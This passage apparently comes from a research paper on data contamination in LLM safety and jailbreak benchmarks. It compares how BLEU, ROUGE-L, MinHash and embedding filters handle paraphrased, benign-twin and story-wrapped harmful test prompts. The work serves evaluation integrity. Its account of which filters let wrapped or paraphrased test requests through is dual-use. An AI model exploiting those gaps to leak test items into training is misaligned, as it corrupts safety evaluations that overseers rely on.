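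Tracing prompts to their origin works better where the records exist. JailbreakBench labels each request with its source, so a researcher who plans to test on AdvBench can drop the 18 requests that came from it from the training data. Golchin and Wetter likewise excluded the 25 shared prompts before testing on StrongREJECT. Labels are less helpful once someone has rewritten a prompt, as Luo and colleagues did with some of the BeaverTails questions, so researchers still need to search for prompts with similar meaning.

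### Which of P, C and W the filters would pass

Dataset developers use filters both to keep training data from overlapping with a test and to remove repeats within one dataset. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), which proposes a safety training method, used a filter for the first purpose. It used a language model to generate harmful training queries, then removed any with a BLEU score above 0.3 against a request in HarmBench's standard set.

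The table assumes that T is already in the comparison set and that each filter compares P, C and W with it.

| Source of the filter | Rule for removal | P (paraphrase) | C (benign twin) | W (wrapped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *REACT* | identical text | passes | passes | passes |
| *Circuit Breakers* | BLEU above 0.3 | passes | removed | passes |
| Uppaal and colleagues | ROUGE-L above 0.7 | passes | removed | passes |
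| *Chain of Risk* | MinHash, cut-off not stated | passes at any usual cut-off | depends on settings | passes at any usual cut-off |
| *SALAD-Bench* | hashing with sentence embeddings, cut-off not stated | depends on encoder and cut-off | depends on encoder and cut-off | may pass |
| Luo and colleagues | cosine similarity, cut-off not stated | depends on cut-off | depends on cut-off | may pass |
| Golchin and Wetter | cosine similarity of 0.9 | probably passes | uncertain | probably passes |

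The BLEU filter errs by keeping training queries it should remove, which is worse than removing too many. The language model can replace a query that was removed merely for resembling a test prompt, but keeping P or W puts a request from the test into the training data.

Uppaal and colleagues used their filter within a test set, where errors have different consequences. Missing a paraphrase gives one request extra weight, and removing a benign twin loses a useful comparison. The filter compares prompts only within the same category of harm and type of task, so two nearly identical prompts would both survive if one were classified as "explanation" and the other as "planning". It also doesn't compare the finished prompts with their seeds, which came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset some developers use for safety training.

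Some benign twins differ more from their harmful prompts than C does. Chao and colleagues pair a request for a business model for a fake charity with a harmless one about businesses that misused charitable donations. The two share only the phrase "donations for personal gain". Their BLEU score is about 0.18, so the harmless version would pass the filter at 0.3. A wording filter is most likely to remove twins made with minimal edits, which are also the best at exposing a model that reacts to vocabulary.

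Whether MinHash removes C depends on how the program splits the text. With a similarity cut-off of 0.8, it would remove C if it compared single words but keep C if it compared trigrams. *Chain of Risk* specifies Jaccard similarity between tokens but gives neither the n-gram length nor the cut-off.

Embedding filters can remove P, but if the encoder places C closer to T than it places P, they can't remove P without also removing C. W could pass if the story around the request dominated its embedding.

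Luo and colleagues used all-mpnet-base-v2 to filter by similarity the queries that a language model generated for JailBreakV, and kept generating until few new ones passed. The resulting 2,000 requests had an average similarity of 0.12, the lowest of the eight datasets they compared, which is unsurprising given the filter. They then turned these requests into jailbreaks and paired 5,000 distinct text prompts with four kinds of image, so each prompt appears four times in the text of the 20,000 test cases.
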